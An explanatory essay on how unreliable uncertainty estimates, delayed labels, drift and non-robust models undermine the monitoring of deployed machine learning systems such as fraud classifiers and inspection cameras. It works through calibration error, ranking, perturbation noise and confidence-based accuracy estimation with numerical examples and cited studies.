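# How unreliable uncertainty estimates degrade the monitoring of machine learning models

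## What a monitor measures and what an uncertainty estimate claims

A monitor is a procedure that watches a machine learning model in use and raises an alarm when the model seems to be failing. The model might flag suspicious card payments or estimate which hospital patients are about to get worse. Its developers test it before release on data with known correct answers. After release, the data change, software upstream of the model breaks, and people adapt to its decisions, so the test results become a poorer guide to its current performance. The monitor tracks numbers called quality indicators over time, such as estimated accuracy or the average confidence of the model's answers.

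Many of these indicators depend on uncertainty estimates, numbers meant to express how likely a model is to be wrong. When the estimates are unreliable, an indicator can jump even though the model works as well as before, or stay flat while the model gets worse. An engineer who sees a jump cannot easily tell whether the fault lies in the data, the model or only the indicator.

Ordinary software monitoring does not help much here, because it tracks whether the server is up and how fast it responds, and a model can do well on both while giving wrong answers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, calls these silent failures. It also found little evidence on how well existing monitors work. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 (mostly the tools' own websites) give no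 formal evaluation, and only nine report one from live production.

### Why the correct answers come late

A bank might use a classifier that gives every card payment a fraud score between 0 and 1. The bank may then approve low-scoring payments, send ambiguous ones to an analyst and block the highest-scoring ones, as Deng describes in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026). To judge the classifier, the bank needs the true label of each payment, fraud or genuine.

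An alert is the quickest way to get a label for a payment, because investigators check the payment and their finding becomes its label, as *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) explains. The delay ranges from a few minutes to several days, according to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022). But the few investigators can check only some of the alerts. For payments that raised no alert, the bank has to wait for customers to report charges they did not make, and *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some customers rarely check their statements. Some frauds are therefore permanently recorded as genuine payments.

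*Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes how fraud labels are delayed in Microsoft's transaction database. The system sets the fraud flag of each new purchase to "False" and changes it to "True" only if a chargeback arrives, a refund that the cardholder's bank initiates after a dispute. The most recent weeks therefore appear to have less fraud than they did. A count of missed frauds is too low until the chargebacks have arrived, and by then it is out of date.

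Blocked payments are a harder case because a payment that never went through cannot produce a chargeback, so the bank may never learn whether the customer was honest. Similarly, when a doctor acts on a warning and the patient stays well, it is unclear whether the warning was wrong or the treatment worked. Naveed and colleagues list these problems together with labels that arrive late or never arrive, and 15 of their sources report them.

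Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period. It lasts days or weeks for card fraud and can last months or years in clinical use. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates the effect of this delay on a monitor for a mental-health classifier. The monitor raised an alarm when precision (defined below) fell more than 5% below its starting level. With instant labels, the alarm came shortly after the classifier began to degrade. With labels a month late, no alarm came within the simulated window. This result follows almost directly from the set-up, since the month took up 18 of the window's 20 steps, though such a set-up is not unrealistic.

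### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

A monitor can use inputs, outputs and outcomes. Inputs are the data given to the model, such as the amount, merchant, country and hour of a payment. Outputs are the model's decision and its confidence in that decision. Inputs and outputs are available for every payment immediately. Outcomes are the true labels, which arrive late and only for some payments, and those payments are not a representative sample. Alert systems already use a partial remedy. *FAA Framework* (2025), which deals with fraud investigations, reports that they routinely send a random subset of payments to manual review, regardless of score.

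Most monitors use inputs and outputs to some degree in place of the missing outcomes. Deng proves that this substitution always requires an assumption. For example, none of the payments that the bank approved automatically today has a label yet. Two possible worlds could agree on every input, score and label received so far, even though none of today's approved payments is fraudulent in one world and all of them are in the other. A procedure that uses only the shared data must produce the same result in both worlds, so it cannot guarantee a low error rate in both. This is a worst-case argument, and nobody expects every approved payment to be fraudulent. But a monitor without fresh labels still relies on an assumption, stated or not, about how much the relation between data and outcomes can have changed.

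### The model's mistakes and the monitor's

Suppose the bank handles 100,000 payments in a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. The classifier flags 500 payments, and 150 of those are fraudulent. Accuracy is the share of all payments that the classifier gets right. Here it catches 150 frauds and leaves 99,450 genuine payments alone, so its accuracy is 99.6%. A classifier that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99.8%, despite catching no fraud. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, here 150 of 500, or 30%. The other 350 flagged payments are false positives, which are genuine payments that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is their share of all genuine payments, 350 of 99,800, or about 0.35%.

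The bank can compute precision from the flagged payments alone, if somebody investigates them. Accuracy and the false-positive rate also require labels for the payments it approved, and the blind period affects those labels most.

A monitor can also make mistakes. It raises a false alarm when nothing it is meant to detect has happened. False alarms send engineers looking for faults that do not exist, and after enough of them the engineers stop looking. They differ from false positives, which are mistakes by the model and might, for example, annoy a customer at a till. The literature often uses one term for both. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), for example, uses "low false-positive rate" to mean that its monitor raises few alarms during changes in the data that do not harm the model's performance.

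### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. If a yes/no classifier's score is the probability *p* of fraud, and it answers "fraud" whenever *p* exceeds 0.5, its confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, as defined in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026). A payment with a score of 0.03 gets the answer "genuine" with a confidence of 0.97. A very low score therefore means high confidence, and confidence is lowest when the score is near 0.5. Confidence is the most common uncertainty estimate, but disagreement among several separately trained models can serve the same purpose.

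A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with how often it is right: of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook, write this as P(Ŷ = Y | C = c) = c for every confidence level c, where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the correct one and C the confidence. Real data seldom contain many answers with exactly the same confidence, so the usual measure sorts them into groups, or bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, averaged over the bins with larger bins counting for more:

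$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *M* is the number of bins (typically ten), |B_m| is the number of answers in bin *m*, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 answers at 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0 = 0.05. Average confidence (0.75) also exceeds overall accuracy (0.70) by 0.05. If 70 of the less confident answers had been right, the ECE would have risen to 0.10, but average confidence and accuracy would both have been 0.75, because overconfidence in the first bin would have canceled underconfidence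 in the second. A monitor that tracks only average confidence cannot detect this miscalibration.

The ECE needs true labels, so nobody can compute it during the blind period, when a check on the model's confidence would be most useful. Its value also depends on how many labels there are. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulation of a perfectly calibrated model, in which the ECE was computed with 15 equal-width bins for each of a million samples of 200 answers. The true error was zero, but the measured error was systematically large, because accuracy in a small bin differs from confidence by chance and the formula counts every gap as a positive number. Bins with equal numbers of answers reduce this bias but do not remove it. The ECE of a well-calibrated model will therefore tend to rise in a week with few labels, even if the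 model has not changed.

### Calibration is not ranking

Calibration concerns groups of answers and does not guarantee that confidence separates the right answers from the wrong ones. The standard measure of that separation is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is the fraction of such bets won, with ties counting as half a win. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

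In the example with 200 answers, the bet wins about 62% of the time. Relabeling every 0.9 as 0.8 reduces the ECE to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.62, because the order of the answers is the same. Giving all 200 answers a confidence of 0.7, the overall accuracy, also reduces the ECE to zero, but the AUROC drops to 0.5 because the confidence then contains no information about which answers are wrong. Mucsányi and colleagues describe this use of a constant confidence as a way to game the ECE, and it requires no knowledge of individual answers.

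The opposite combination also occurs. A clinical model may rank patients correctly by risk and still overestimate every patient's risk, as *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) points out. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined both properties in a language model, GPT-4.1, on 554 decisions about where to place something. The model was right 53% of the time, with an average confidence of 97%. Rescaling its probabilities brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy and cut the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157, but did not make confidence better at distinguishing errors from correct decisions. The AUROC went from 0.644 to 0.623, a change that was not statistically significant.

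When a model's confidence scores only weakly separate correct answers from wrong ones, filtering out errors also removes many correct answers, even if the model is well calibrated. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, in line with published values for factual questions. Withholding the least confident answers until the error rate falls to 5% discards 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss is still about 28%. These figures come from simulated data, so their rough size matters more than the exact percentages.

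Whether a monitor needs calibration or good ranking depends on its job. Estimating last week's accuracy from average confidence (the idea behind a family of estimators discussed later) requires calibration but not good ranking. A monitor that chooses which payments an analyst should review only needs good ranking.

### What can go wrong between input and answer

A perturbation is a small change to an input that leaves its correct answer unchanged, such as putting a merchant's name in capitals or slightly blurring a photograph. Robustness is the degree to which a model's outputs stay the same, or stay correct, under perturbation. A fraud score that rises from 0.2 to 0.7 because the merchant's name is in capitals is not robust, and an indicator that averages such scores will be noisy.

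Drift is any change over time in the data a deployed model receives. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. For example, the bank sees more foreign hotel bookings in July than in March, but each is just as likely to be fraudulent. In concept drift, the relation itself changes, as when fraudsters learn to imitate small grocery purchases and a pattern that used to be safe no longer is. Solozobov stresses how differently the two appear to a monitor without labels. Covariate shift shows up in the inputs, where drift statistics are designed to measure it, but concept drift can leave the inputs looking unchanged, and fraudsters have an incentive to keep them that way.

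The other two terms apply to single cases. A data anomaly is an input that is corrupt, wrongly recorded or unlike those the model was built for, such as an amount that arrives in cents instead of euros after a software update. A model error is a wrong answer to a valid, correctly recorded input, such as when the classifier blocks an honest customer's payment for a wedding dress. Usage varies between authors. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, an earlier review (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), uses "data drift" for what others call covariate shift.

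These categories are distinct in principle but often look alike on a dashboard. The cents-for-euros bug multiplies every amount by a hundred, which looks like a large covariate shift. A fall in average confidence could come from that bug, from the summer hotel bookings or from a change in the model. In the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, tracing a symptom to its cause was the most frequently reported difficulty, mentioned in 31 sources.

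There are four main views on what a monitor should trust. The first is that the model must be stable under perturbation, because otherwise the monitor's indicators won't move for a good reason. The second is that the monitor can rely on a calibrated model's confidence, because the model's probabilities can be used to estimate its accuracy on new data without the correct answers, which is called label-free estimation. The third is that the monitor should watch the input data, which is available immediately and doesn't depend on the judgement of the model under suspicion. The fourth is that none of these can show that a model is right, so the bank should pay to check a sample of the model's answers against true labels.

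## The case for making the model robust before monitoring it

Accuracy, precision and the false-positive rate are all calculated from counts of right and wrong answers. The case for robustness starts from the worry that these counts mean little if a trivial change to the inputs would have changed them. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) made this argument about self-driving cars in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*. Writing from DENSO, a Japanese car-parts maker, they wanted to know whether engineers could apply the usual quality standards for software to a system that contains a neural network.

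### Why correct behavior is hard to count

The ISO/IEC 25000 series, known as SQuARE, breaks quality down into measures, typically ratios of two counts. Functional correctness, for example, is X = 1 − A/B, where A is the number of functions that work incorrectly and B is the number of functions considered. With conventional software, an engineer can test each function and count the failures. But a neural network may detect a pedestrian in one image and miss the same pedestrian in another that differs only by noise no human can see. Whether pedestrian detection counts as working then depends on which image the tester picked, so A is uncertain, and so is every ratio that contains it. B is also uncertain, because pedestrians can be young or old and may carry bags or umbrellas, and it is unclear whether detecting all of them is one function or many.

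Kuwajima and colleagues then checked each of the standard's 366 measure elements, the quantities that go into the ratios, against four characteristics of machine learning models: missing requirements, missing design specifications, poor interpretability and poor robustness. They found a problem in 20 of the 1,464 combinations. Missing requirements accounted for eight of these and poor robustness for seven. Three of the seven arise because a slight input change can reverse the output, and the other four because some failures are so rare that a test of limited length misses them.

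Twenty out of 1,464 is 1.4%, and the figure is based on three engineers' judgment rather than a measurement. But the affected elements include the numbers of incorrect functions and of failures detected during observation, which are close to what a monitor is meant to track.

A monitor compares yesterday's error count with last month's to detect whether the model has got worse, but the two may differ only because the lighting was different. This is possible even though each count is exact, since a model normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input.

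As a remedy, Kuwajima and colleagues suggest adding a number of trials and a variance to measures that are currently single numbers. They note that "perturbed trials can quantify the uncertainty" but give no procedure. A simple version for a monitor would be to run the model several times on the same day's inputs, with a different perturbation each time, and compute the indicator after each run. The spread of the results would show how far the indicator can move when nothing important has changed.

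### Noise that averages out and noise that does not

Suppose a classifier inspects 10,000 machine parts a day through a camera. A hundred are defective, and it catches all of them. Of the 9,900 sound parts, it always flags 99 by mistake, so its false-positive rate is 1% and its precision is 100 out of 199, or about 50%. Another 297 sound parts pass under normal conditions, but they lie so close to the decision boundary between "sound" and "defective" that a perturbation flips each one's classification with probability one half.

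If the perturbations are independent, such as a speck of dust on one part and a slight vibration under another, 148.5 of the 297 flip on average, with a standard deviation of √(297 × ½ × ½), or about 9. The classifier then produces about 248 false positives a day, and the false-positive rate stays very close to 2.5%. The flips make the classifier worse but add little noise to the indicator. The spread would be similar if the number of parts that are always flagged varied by chance around 99 from day to day.

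Now suppose a technician changes the camera's exposure setting, making every image slightly brighter. If the 297 parts are borderline for the same reason, they all flip together. False positives rise from 99 to 396, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 4%, and precision falls from 50% to 20% (100 out of 496). If the brighter setting is on for a random half of all days, each borderline part flips with probability one half and the average is 148.5 flips a day, the same as when parts flip independently. But the standard deviation is also 148.5, which is 17 times larger than with independent flips.

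Most real disturbances fall between these extremes. If *m* borderline cases each flip with probability *q*, and ρ is the correlation between any two flips, then the number of flips *F* has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(F) = m\,q\,(1-q)\,\bigl[\,1 + (m-1)\,\rho\,\bigr]$$

The standard deviation is 9 when the correlation ρ is 0 and 148.5 when ρ is 1. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.01 roughly doubles the standard deviation, to 17.

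More data reduces only the independent part of the noise. If the plant inspects a hundred times as many parts, the noise that independent flips add to the false-positive rate falls from 0.087 to 0.009 percentage points. With a fully shared disturbance, the noise stays at 1.5 points. With a correlation of 0.01, it falls from 0.17 to 0.15 points, and further data would not reduce it noticeably. Averaging over many days helps if the disturbance comes and goes, but not if a technician leaves the new setting on, because the error is then the same every day.

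The example also shows why one might fix the model rather than adjust the monitor to tolerate the jump. An alarm would be justified, because the plant now rejects 297 more sound parts a day. But a monitor without labels would only detect that the number of flagged parts had risen from 199 to 496, which could equally mean a bad batch. A classifier unaffected by the brightness would avoid both the extra rejections and the ambiguous alarm.

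Perturbed trials should therefore include perturbations shared by all the images. An engineer who perturbs each image separately will measure a spread of about 9 and conclude that the indicator is steady. Brightening all the day's images by the same amount in one trial and blurring them all in the next would expose the 297 parts. Some alarm rules use the resulting band of values, as a later section explains.

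### Where shared disturbances come from

A shared disturbance can occur without any change in the data. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers at Amazon and kept the 158 that clearly beat random guessing. They ran each classifier on the same texts while changing one setting at a time, such as the number of texts processed together or the numerical precision. Repeating a run with identical settings gave identical results, so any difference came from the changed setting.

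The biggest effect came from padding, the blank tokens that a server adds to short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. The classifiers built on GPT-2, an older language model, have padding on the left and number word positions from the left edge, so extra padding shifts the position of every real word and changes the model's input. Changing the padded length changed about one in five labels in these classifiers and none in those built on BERT, which have padding on the right. Numbering the positions from the first real word removed the problem. Two newer models, Qwen3 and ModernBERT, also showed no label changes, so operators of current models may never encounter this fault.

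These results complicate the inspection example. Changes in numerical execution flipped labels only where the two leading classes were nearly tied, as the example assumes, but padding flipped labels across a wide range of confidence. A shared cause also need not push every case in the same direction. If as many answers flip from positive to negative as the other way round, an indicator can stay flat even though many customers get a different decision. Kasa and colleagues warn that aggregate accuracy does not depend on which examples flip.

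A model's confidence can change without its answer changing. In 16-bit arithmetic, changing the batch shape shifted up to 56.7 percentage points of probability between classes, and the few labels that changed were mostly near-ties. Average confidence could therefore jump after a routine server change. Attackers can also deliberately alter a model's confidence without changing its answer.

Retraining is another shared disturbance, because the new version of the model scores every case. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) reports that when researchers repeatedly retrained models that estimate patients' risk, the decisions that flipped were concentrated near the clinical threshold. Predicted risks varied more for neural networks than for logistic regression, and less when resampled training sets contained 5,000 patients instead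 of 500.

Predictions for rare classes are the least stable. On the three most imbalanced chemistry datasets in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), they were two to four times as unstable across retrainings as predictions for the common class. Defective parts are the rare class in the inspection example, so the assumption that the classifier always catches all 100 of them is probably too optimistic.

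### Training on perturbed inputs

*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal definition of robustness. A model *f* is robust at an input *x* if no perturbed input *x′* within a distance ε of *x* changes the output by more than δ:

$$\sup_{x' :\, d(x,x') \le \varepsilon} d_Y\bigl(f(x), f(x')\bigr) \le \delta$$

Here *d* measures the distance between inputs and *d_Y* the distance between outputs. The most direct way to make the model robust is to train it on perturbed inputs and penalize changes in its output.

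Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tried to make guard models, which are classifiers that check a chatbot's replies for harmful content, more robust. The existing models were sensitive to wording. One gave a polite refusal a safety score of 0.98 but gave another refusal with much the same meaning 0.41, which classified it as "unsafe". For each reply, the researchers used a language model to generate paraphrases, computed one target score for the whole set, and trained the guard model to give every paraphrase that score, a procedure that needs no labels.

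Using the mean score of the paraphrases as the target often gave the fewest flips, but it pushed scores upward until the model called nearly everything safe, and accuracy fell. The researchers therefore adjusted the target according to which way the scores in each set were skewed, usually placing it on the less safe side. With that target, accuracy on a separate benchmark rose in five of the six models and fell slightly in one.

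The table shows the results for the six models from Meta, IBM and Google. The flip rate is the share of replies for which at least one paraphrase reverses the label.

| Guard model | Flip rate before → after | ECE before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 0.283 → 0.185 |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 0.256 → 0.183 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 0.047 → 0.089 |
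| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 0.087 → 0.127 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 0.483 → 0.423 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 0.483 → 0.444 |

Flips became rarer in every model. The starting rates overstate how often a typical user would see a flip, because they give equal weight to three groups of replies, those the model scored as clearly unsafe, ambiguous and clearly safe. Even before training, fewer than 1% of replies in the clearly safe group had a paraphrase that flipped the label. Some flips may also have been correct, because the language model that checked the paraphrases made mistakes. One example pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which is a different instruction.

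Robust training had mixed effects on calibration. Pinneri and Louizos emphasize improvements of up to 40%, and the average ECE did fall, from 0.273 to 0.242, but ECE rose in both Granite models, which were already well calibrated. A likely reason is that robust training lowered the models' confidence, which helps only a model that was too confident. The evidence comes from a follow-up test with temperature scaling, a method that uses labeled data to find a single number by which to divide a model's raw scores. A number above 1 lowers the model's confidence and a number below 1 raises it. For the larger Granite model, the best number was 0.96 before robust training, when its confidence was about right, and 0.57 afterward, when it was underconfident. For the larger LLaMA Guard, the number fell from 5.0 to 3.2, so the model was still overconfident but less so.

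Calibrating a model does not make its answers stable. Temperature scaling moves scores toward or away from 0.5 but never across it, so with a threshold of 0.5, every paraphrase that flipped the label before scaling still flips it afterward. Robust training followed by temperature scaling gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in five of the six models, but the smaller Granite model remained worse calibrated than the original. An operator who wants both stable answers and calibrated scores therefore has to work on each, and calibration requires true labels.

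### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces random or natural perturbations with the worst ones the developer can find. At each step, an algorithm searches for the small change to a training input that most increases the model's error, and the model then trains on the altered input.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 11 adversarially trained image classifiers with their ordinary counterparts, as part of a study of 326 models. They measured robustness as the share of its normal accuracy that a model keeps under a disturbance. Under deliberate attack, robustness was 0.52 for the adversarially trained models and 0.12 for the ordinary ones. Under common corruptions, such as compression artifacts and changes in contrast, the adversarially trained models scored slightly lower, at 0.62 against 0.66, though the difference may be chance. The second result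 matters more for most monitors, because dirty cameras and changed settings are far more common than attacks on the inspection line.

Adversarial training did not improve calibration in that comparison. Calibration error rose from 0.0056 to 0.0068, though the statistical evidence for this increase was weak. Across all 326 models, adversarial robustness and calibration were not significantly correlated. An earlier study by Grabinski and colleagues (2022) found that adversarial training improved the calibration of ResNets, a common family of image models. Hesse and colleagues covered a wider range of models, so the benefit may not extend beyond that family.

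There is a theoretical reason to expect some connection. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) derives an upper limit on the ECE from the robust margin. A margin is the amount by which the model's score for the correct class exceeds the score of its strongest rival, and the robust margin *m_ε* is the smallest margin within a distance ε of the input. With *K* classes, the limit is

$$\mathrm{ECE} \le (K-1)\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-m_\varepsilon(X,Y)}\bigr]$$

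With two classes and a robust margin of 3 on every input, the ECE cannot exceed e⁻³, or about 0.05. With 1,000 classes, the same margin gives a limit of about 50, which is uninformative because the ECE never exceeds 1. Guaranteeing an ECE of at most 0.05 with 1,000 classes would require a margin of about 10. A wrong answer has a negative margin and contributes a term of at least 1 to the average, so the limit for a two-class model that errs on 10% of inputs is at least 0.10. The inequality is therefore most useful for models that already make few mistakes. It gives only an upper limit on calibration error, so a model with small margins may still be well calibrated.

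Some training methods aim to improve both robustness and calibration. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* proposes a training objective that directly enlarges robust margins. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) argue that adversarial training mainly corrects overconfidence. They add a second set of generated examples that expose underconfidence, which appeared in the Granite models.

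### Ensembles and averaged copies

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. In *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) studied ensembles as a remedy for sensitivity to changes in the training data rather than in the inputs, so their results are relevant to the retraining problem. They removed one training example at a time, retrained the model and checked whether its predictions changed. Their main application was verbal autopsy, in which a classifier assigns a cause of death from an interview with relatives or caregivers.

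Subbagging trains each member of an ensemble on a random subset of the data. An unusual example that would strongly influence a single model is missing from many of the subsets, so it can influence only some of the members. Subbagging made unstable classifiers considerably more stable, but it could make stable ones less stable, because the random choice of subsets adds noise. That noise shrinks slowly as members are added. If the members are evenly split on a case, the vote share of 100 members has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and reducing it to half a point takes 10,000 members. An operator should therefore measure how stable the single model is before training an ensemble.

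Edelhertz and colleagues also recommend letting the classifier return more than one class when the leading candidates are nearly tied. In the inspection example, this would put many of the 297 borderline parts into an "undecided" group whose size the monitor could track. It would also require up to 297 manual inspections a day.

Averaging also works with a single model, by running it on several perturbed copies of each input and taking the majority answer. If the model answers "sound" for 60% of a part's perturbed images, a majority vote over 25 independently perturbed copies gives "sound" about 85% of the time. But when the model gives each answer half the time, the vote is just as unstable. Voting therefore narrows the range of unstable cases without eliminating it, and takes 25 times as much computation. It also does little about the new camera setting, which brightens all 25 copies, unless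 the artificial perturbations include brightness changes of that size.

When members or copies disagree, both kinds of averaging produce a probability less extreme than the most confident one. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.5 average to 0.7. This improves the calibration of an overconfident model but can make a well-calibrated one underconfident.

### Instability as a warning signal

Checking whether a model's output changes under perturbation requires no labels, so a monitor can use this instability as an indicator. Kersting, Li and colleagues developed a version of this check at the payments company Visa, partly because fraud labels may arrive months late (*Harmonic Machine Learning Models are Robust*, 2024).

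Their method borrows from physics. The value of a harmonic function at any point equals its average over a ball around that point, as with the height of a soap film stretched across a bent wire. The researchers measure how far a model *f* departs from this property at an input *x*:

$$\gamma(x,r) = \left|\, f(x) - \frac{1}{\mathrm{vol}\,B(x,r)} \int_{B(x,r)} f \, dV \,\right|$$

*B(x, r)* is the ball of radius *r* around *x*. In practice, the monitor runs the model on points placed symmetrically around *x*, and γ is the absolute difference between the average of those outputs and the output at *x*. If a classifier outputs 0 for a payment and 1 for two of the six points around it, γ is |0 − 2/6|, or about 0.33. For a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, γ is zero except within a distance *r* of the decision boundary. The average of γ over a region therefore grows with the length of the boundary,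 which tends to be long and crooked in a model that has memorized noise in its training data.

Kersting and colleagues tested this on a small dataset of wines with two models built from decision trees. The well-fitted model had a test accuracy of 83% and an average γ of 0.014. The other was deliberately overfitted. It got every training example right but only 80% of the test examples, and its average γ was 0.051. Two neural networks showed the same pattern, with γ at 0.016 and 0.027. In both pairs, the worse model had the higher γ, which is computed without labels.

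The results were less clear for images. The researchers took 100 pictures of each of ten animals, changed 25 of the 10,000 pixels in each picture to increase γ, and checked how often the label stayed the same. A Vision Transformer had its highest γ on cats (0.082), yet 76% of the cat pictures kept their label, compared with 68% of the chicken pictures, for which γ was only 0.027. γ was more informative when combined with the probability the model gave to its answer. Each image also required about 20 extra runs of the model, even though the researchers used only 0.1% of the surrounding points.

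They also claim that a change in γ over time must mean drift, but they report no experiment on drifting data. For a fixed model, γ depends only on the inputs, so a lasting change in its average does mean that the mix of inputs has changed. But drift does not always change γ. Inputs can drift in a region far from the boundary, where γ is zero before and after, and concept drift can occur without any change in the inputs. γ is also zero for any straight-line function, however steep. A fraud score that rises in a straight line from 0.3 to 0.7 over a tiny range of amounts therefore counts as perfectly harmonic, even though its answer reverses within that range. A perturbed trial that counts reversals would catch this.

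*Robustness quantification* (2025) describes a related way to assess single predictions from generative classifiers, which estimate a joint probability distribution of inputs and classes. The method calculates how much that distribution could change before the predicted class changes. If a tiny change is enough, the prediction deserves less trust, even if the classifier's confidence is high.

### Objections and replies

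One objection is that robustness lowers accuracy. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites proofs that adversarial training in linear models increases robustness but lowers ordinary accuracy. In the comparison by Hesse and colleagues, average accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. If the inspection line lost eight points, it would make 800 more mistakes a day, far worse than 297 occasional flips. The line might lose less, since the image models in the comparison had to choose among 1,000 classes. Another objection, raised by Bayram and Ahmed in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production* (2024), a survey of deployed systems, is that robustness checks can slow a system down and highly robust systems can be harder to maintain.

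Supporters can reply that the loss of accuracy comes from a particular method. Five of the six guard models became more accurate when they trained on paraphrases, which shows that accuracy and robustness can rise together when the perturbations resemble ordinary variation in the inputs. Accuracy and adversarial robustness were also positively correlated across all 326 models in the study by Hesse and colleagues. However, the better models also differ in size and training data, so the correlation does not show that making a given model more robust will leave its accuracy intact.

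A more serious objection is that a model becomes robust only to the perturbations its developers thought of. Hesse and colleagues found an extreme case among modern training recipes that combine several techniques, including heavier alteration of the training images. The longest recipe raised robustness to attacks from 0.12 to 0.47 but cut robustness to common corruptions from 0.50 to 0.06. Pinneri and Louizos tested their guard models on styles absent from the training paraphrases, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Flip rates fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, so some of the benefit carried over. But three of the four increases were among replies the model had scored as clearly safe, which probably make up most of a guard model's traffic. For the larger Granite model, the flip rate in that group rose from 19% to 27%.

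The practical way to choose the perturbations is to record which camera settings, lenses and lamps a plant has used and train the model on those. This protects against disturbances that have happened before, but not against the padding problem, which nobody would have listed as an input perturbation.

Finally, a robust model still needs a monitor, because real drift continues. Robustness may even hide it. Suppose developers train the inspection model to ignore faint lines because these have so far been reflections, and a supplier then starts delivering parts with hairline cracks. The model passes the cracked parts, so the number of flagged parts doesn't rise.

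Most supporters would agree that a monitor is needed. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a survey of about 300 papers, treats robustness and the detection of errors during operation as separate safety strategies. Kuwajima and colleagues themselves call for checks on whether operational data have moved away from the test data. Their argument is about what an engineer can infer from a jump in a monitor's indicators. If a model has been trained to be robust to changes in brightness, an engineer who sees the false-positive rate rise from 1% to 4% has less reason to suspect the camera setting, though the training gives her no more reason to trust a rate that stays at 1%.

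## The case for estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

A factory can measure the false-positive rate of its inspection model only if someone re-examines the parts, and a bank has to wait weeks for chargebacks. Supporters of confidence-based estimation argue that a calibrated model's scores already provide an estimate of its error rate. If a calibrated fraud classifier gives each of 1,000 payments a 0.9 probability of fraud, about 100 of them will be genuine, and the bank can calculate this before any customer complains.

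They also argue that the usual substitute for labels, an alarm for changes in the input data, goes off too often. Data drift happens constantly and often does no harm, according to NannyML's *Estimating Model Performance Without Labels*. If hotel bookings double in July and the classifier handles them as well as any other payment, an alarm would lead the bank to investigate and perhaps retrain the model needlessly. A good estimate of accuracy would not change.

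NannyML, a Belgian company, develops monitoring software based on such estimates, so it has a commercial interest in their success. Its staff have also co-written much of the research. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) worked out the theory of the simplest estimator in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, and two of the four researchers work at NannyML. The paper does report several failures, including a flaw in the company's own software.

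### Average confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence of a batch of *n* answers:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

Researchers had long used a model's average confidence to estimate its accuracy, as a baseline for more complex methods. Kivimäki and colleagues proved that for a calibrated model this estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many batches, and that its error shrinks toward zero as the batch grows. The proof treats each answer as the toss of a weighted coin. An answer with a confidence of 0.9 is right with probability 0.9, so the expected number of right answers is the sum of the confidences.

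Suppose the classifier flags three payments, with fraud scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and approves two, with scores of 0.1 and 0.3. Its confidence in the five answers is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, so its expected accuracy is 3.9/5, or 0.78.

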